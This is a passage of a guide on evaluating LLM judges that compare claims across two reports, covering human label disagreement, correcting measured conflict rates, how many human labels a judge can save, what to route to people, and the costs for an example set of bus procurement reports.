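The last limit is lenient, since a judge that picks the first text 59% of the time would pass. The test should also include the flip rate, which is how often the judge changes its verdict when the two texts are swapped. MiniMax M2.7's share of wins for the first answer was within 2 points of 50%, yet its flip rate on MT-Bench pairs was 18%. For an agreement map, the most useful second benchmark is a set of claim pairs from reports like the user's.

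### When the people disagree

The test treats the human labels as correct, but people also disagree about what counts as a conflict. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in three collections of software texts rated by three to nine people. The usual method combines the ratings into one label, such as the median, and measures how closely the judge matches it. This can make a judge look better than a person on the items that people find hardest.

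One collection contains 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe a change to their code. For half of them, people disagreed substantially about how well the message explained the reason for the change. On that half, GPT-4's ratings agreed with the median of six people's ratings at 0.63, on a scale similar to kappa, while the people agreed with one another at only 0.40.

This comparison is unfair because the median smooths out individual quirks, which makes it easier to match than one person's rating. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, agreement was 0.57. The remaining difference between that figure and GPT-4's could be due to chance.

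Selecting only the disputed items can also make a judge appear to beat the human baseline when it has no real advantage. On disputed summaries of computer code, GPT-4 Turbo beat the baseline by 0.43. He et al. then put a person in the judge's place and counted a summary as disputed when the other two raters disagreed. That person also beat the baseline, by 0.48 for one programming language and 0.39 for another.

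Newer judges did not consistently do better. On the same question, across all 400 commit messages, agreement was 0.60 to 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, 0.75 for GPT-4 and 0.78 for a person. The newer judges used prompts from the original studies, which may not suit them. The exact scores are weak evidence of how judges would do on research reports, but the method can be used there too.

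For an agreement map, at least three people should label each pair separately, and the tester should keep their individual labels. The judge's results on unanimous and split pairs then go into separate rows. Suppose three people labelled the 200 pairs in the invented test, and the majority decided:

| Labels | Conflicts | Found by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| All three people chose "conflict" | 15 | 8 (53%) |
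| Two of the three chose "conflict" | 10 | 2 (20%) |

The judge does worse on the disputed conflicts, but it also misses nearly half of the clear ones, so human disagreement doesn't fully explain its low recall. The method He et al. used to compare a judge with a single person works best with four or more people, because the median of two ratings is not much steadier than one rating.

Some disagreements come from vague instructions. If people can't agree whether savings of 20% and 35% conflict, a clearer rule for differences of degree may settle many such pairs. Where disagreement remains, He and colleagues recommend leaving the item to people. In a map, the judge can label the item "undecided".

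### Correcting a measured rate

Suppose a company has compared many pairs of reports and wants to know how often its two writers conflict. The judge flags 14% of the matched pairs as conflicts. In a test, the judge caught 85% of true conflicts (its recall) and cleared 95% of the other pairs (its specificity). The 14% therefore contains some false alarms and leaves out some real conflicts:

share flagged = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

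Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

= (0.14 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.80 = 11.25%

About 113 conflicts would occur in 1,000 pairs. The judge would find 96 of them, miss 17 and raise 44 false alarms. The correction estimates these totals but can't identify which conflicts the judge missed, so it doesn't correct the errors in any single map.

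Rogan and Gladen devised the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues adapted it to judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). When they tested it on comparisons of chatbot answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as judge, it brought the average error in six models' win rates close to zero.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a task much like matching claims. GPT-5.4 classified pairs of points from two reviews of the same scientific paper as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known labels, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs (87%) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (97%). The researchers used those rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs.

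Even a small error in the estimated specificity matters at that scale. If nearly all the pairs were dissimilar, a false-alarm rate of 3.2% would produce about 2,100 wrong matches. But that rate comes from three errors in 94 pairs, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 1% to 9%, or about 700 to 5,900 wrong matches.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in the test and in later use. If the judge cleared only 90% of non-conflicting pairs in the company's newer reports, the same 14% would correspond to a true rate of 5.3% instead of 11.25%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how such a change in error rates can mislead someone comparing two models.

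Fiedler had Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B grade answers by two smaller models, and measured judge quality as recall plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the correction formula. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's, while Gemma scored 0.18 and 0.53. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, a corrected comparison could confidently favour the worse model. The differences were much smaller on maths questions. A company should therefore measure the judge's error rates again when it replaces one of its report writers or moves to a new subject.

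Weak judges also magnify errors, because the correction divides by the judge's score on Fiedler's measure. The judge with 85% recall and 95% specificity scores 0.80, so an error of one point in the share it flags becomes 1.25 points in the corrected rate. For the judge in the 200-pair test, which scores 0.31, the same error becomes 3.2 points.

### How many human labels a judge can save

If people have to label pairs anyway, they could simply count the conflicts in a random sample. Suppose the better judge has labelled 1,000 pairs, and people have time to label 200 more. The true rate is 11.25%, and there are four ways to estimate it:

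| Use of the 200 human labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Measure the judge's error rates on 100 conflicts and 100 other pairs, then correct its rate | ±5.5 points |
| The same, on 44 conflicts and 156 other pairs | ±4.9 points |
| Count the conflicts in 200 random pairs, without the judge | ±4.4 points |
| Count them in 200 random pairs and adjust with the judge's labels | ±3.3 points |

The second row divides the labels using a rule from Lee and colleagues. Most pairs here don't conflict, so an error in the false-alarm rate matters more than an error in recall, and the judge needs more testing on non-conflicting pairs. But if the main question is how many conflicts the judge misses, the test needs more conflicting pairs.

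Counting without the judge works better than the simple correction in this case. Lee and colleagues found the same for seven judges on chatbot comparisons, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close to making the correction worthwhile. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to make it worthwhile.

The last row starts with the human count and adjusts it for luck in the sample. If the judge flags 15% of the 200 random pairs but 14% of the other 1,000, the sample probably contains slightly too many conflicts, so the estimate moves down a little. The size of the adjustment depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the people's.

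Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how much such methods can save. If c is the correlation between the judge's labels and the correct ones, then even with unlimited judge labels,

largest gain in effective sample size = 1 / (1 − c²)

They then proved that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, using it can at most halve the number of human checks needed. For example, if 90% of a writer's claims are true and the judge is right about 85% of them, 200 human checks plus any number of judge verdicts are worth at most 400 human checks.

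The proof covers right-or-wrong verdicts, a random sample and methods that are correct on average. Dorner and colleagues measured the possible gain on two benchmarks with models from 2024 or earlier. It was below a factor of two, often far below, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Larger gains are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

Labelling a pair of claims can be such a task. For the better judge in the example, c is 0.73 and the largest gain is 2.1, slightly above the limit. The limit does not apply because this judge labels 94% of the pairs correctly, while only 89% of the pairs are free of conflict. For the judge in the 200-pair test, c is 0.31 and the largest gain is 1.1, so 200 human labels would be worth at most 222. The program that always answers "agree" would save no labels, even though its raw agreement is 87.5%.

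### What to send to a person

A test gives the judge's error rates, but someone still has to decide which rows of a particular map to check. Three rules cover most of the risk:

1. **Check every conflict that could change the decision.** The same applies to undecided pairs, and to a difference of degree if the decision depends on which figure is right, as it may with the saving on bus maintenance.
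2. **Read all the unique claims and check the important ones.** If the grant closes in June 2027, as only report A claims, the city may have to order sooner. A reader who knows the decision can pick out such claims faster than a judge that knows only the reports.
3. **Trace a random sample of agreements to their sources.** The judge may have overlooked a conflict, or both reports may be wrong. The checker should record these errors separately, because a better judge fixes only the first kind.

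The sample has to be random because people tend to pick the agreements that look suspicious, and those reveal little about the rest. An agreement that the whole decision depends on, such as the purchase price, is worth checking even if it isn't in the sample.

Checking a small sample of agreements from one map is a weak safeguard. If 2 of the 14 agreements in the bus example are false, checking 5 at random finds at least one of them 60% of the time. Sampling becomes more useful when results from many maps are pooled. If 60 randomly chosen agreements contain no error, the true error rate is probably below 5%.

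The judge's recall should determine how many of the agreements a person reads. With a recall of 85%, the judge would probably mislabel at most one of the four bus conflicts. With a recall of 40%, it would mislabel two or three, most likely as agreements. A person should read every agreement in the map when recall is that low, because reading the two quoted claims side by side takes about half a minute and reveals many of these errors.

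### Letting the judge decide when to ask

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduces a method that sends only the judge's uncertain verdicts to a person. A cheap model judges each item first and estimates its confidence. If the confidence is too low, a stronger model judges the item. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict, and a person can take over.

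A model's stated confidence is usually too high, so Jung and colleagues estimate confidence by simulating several people's judgments. They show the model a few examples of one person's past choices and ask it to predict that person's verdict on the new item. They repeat this with examples from up to five people and average the predictions. Confidence is low when the predictions disagree.

The method sets the confidence threshold using about 500 items that people have labelled. It starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it step by step. At each step, it calculates how high the judge's true error rate could plausibly be, and it stops before that upper limit exceeds the target error rate. Suppose the target is 90% agreement with people, which allows a 10% error rate, and the judge is wrong on 8 of 100 accepted items. The upper limit is about 13%, so the threshold has to stay stricter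 even though the observed error rate is 8%.

The user chooses both the target and the acceptable risk of missing it. Jung and colleagues set that risk at 10% and repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different random splits of the data:

| Task | Target agreement | Items judged | Runs that met the target | Runs that met it without the safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing summaries | 90% | 56% | 91% | 48% |
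| Comparing chatbot answers | 85% | 63% | 91% | 54% |

The last column is for GPT-4 Turbo with a threshold based only on the observed error rate. The other columns are for a chain of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. These models are old, and current judges could probably handle more of the items at the same target.

The guarantee depends on the labelled items being a random sample of the kind of items the judge will evaluate later. Jung and colleagues tested one case where they were not, setting the threshold on answers from one group of chatbots and testing it on answers from another. The method still met its target in more than 90% of runs. But they did not test a change of subject, such as from transport reports to medical ones, where the judge might make quite different mistakes.

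The guarantee also covers only agreement with the majority of people, who may be wrong, and it is an average over all accepted verdicts, which can hide missed conflicts. In the 200-pair test, 160 of the judge's 175 "agree" labels were right, or 91%. A system that accepted only those labels could meet a target of 85% and still overlook 15 of the 25 conflicts. For an agreement map, a separate target for the "agree" labels is safer, such as allowing no more than 2% of them to be missed conflicts.

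### The cost for the bus reports

Suppose it takes ten minutes to trace one claim to its source. A conflict or difference of degree takes twenty, because each side has its own claim. The office decides that all four conflicts matter, as do one difference of degree and 8 of the 45 unique claims:

| Rows in the map | Rows checked | Minutes per row | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 conflicts | 4 | 20 | 80 |
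| 2 differences of degree | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 45 unique claims | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| 14 agreements | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 65 in total | 18 | | 230 |

Reading all the agreements and unique claims, at half a minute each, adds about 30 minutes and brings the total to 4 hours and 20 minutes, compared with almost 12 hours for tracing every row. These figures don't include phone calls to the electricity company or a winter trial of the longest route. Checking the other nine agreements would take another hour and a half, which is worth doing for an order of 120 buses.

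The method from *Trust or Escalate* would take more time than it saves on a single map. Setting the threshold takes 25 hours if three people each spend a minute on 500 pairs, while the bus map has only 20 pairs to label. A consultancy that compares 200 pairs of reports a year would have about 4,000 matched pairs, at 20 per comparison. If the judge could handle 60% of them, and a person would otherwise spend a minute on each, the method would save 40 hours. After subtracting the 25 hours of setup, the consultancy would save 15 hours in the first year, if the reports stay similar enough for the threshold to remain valid.
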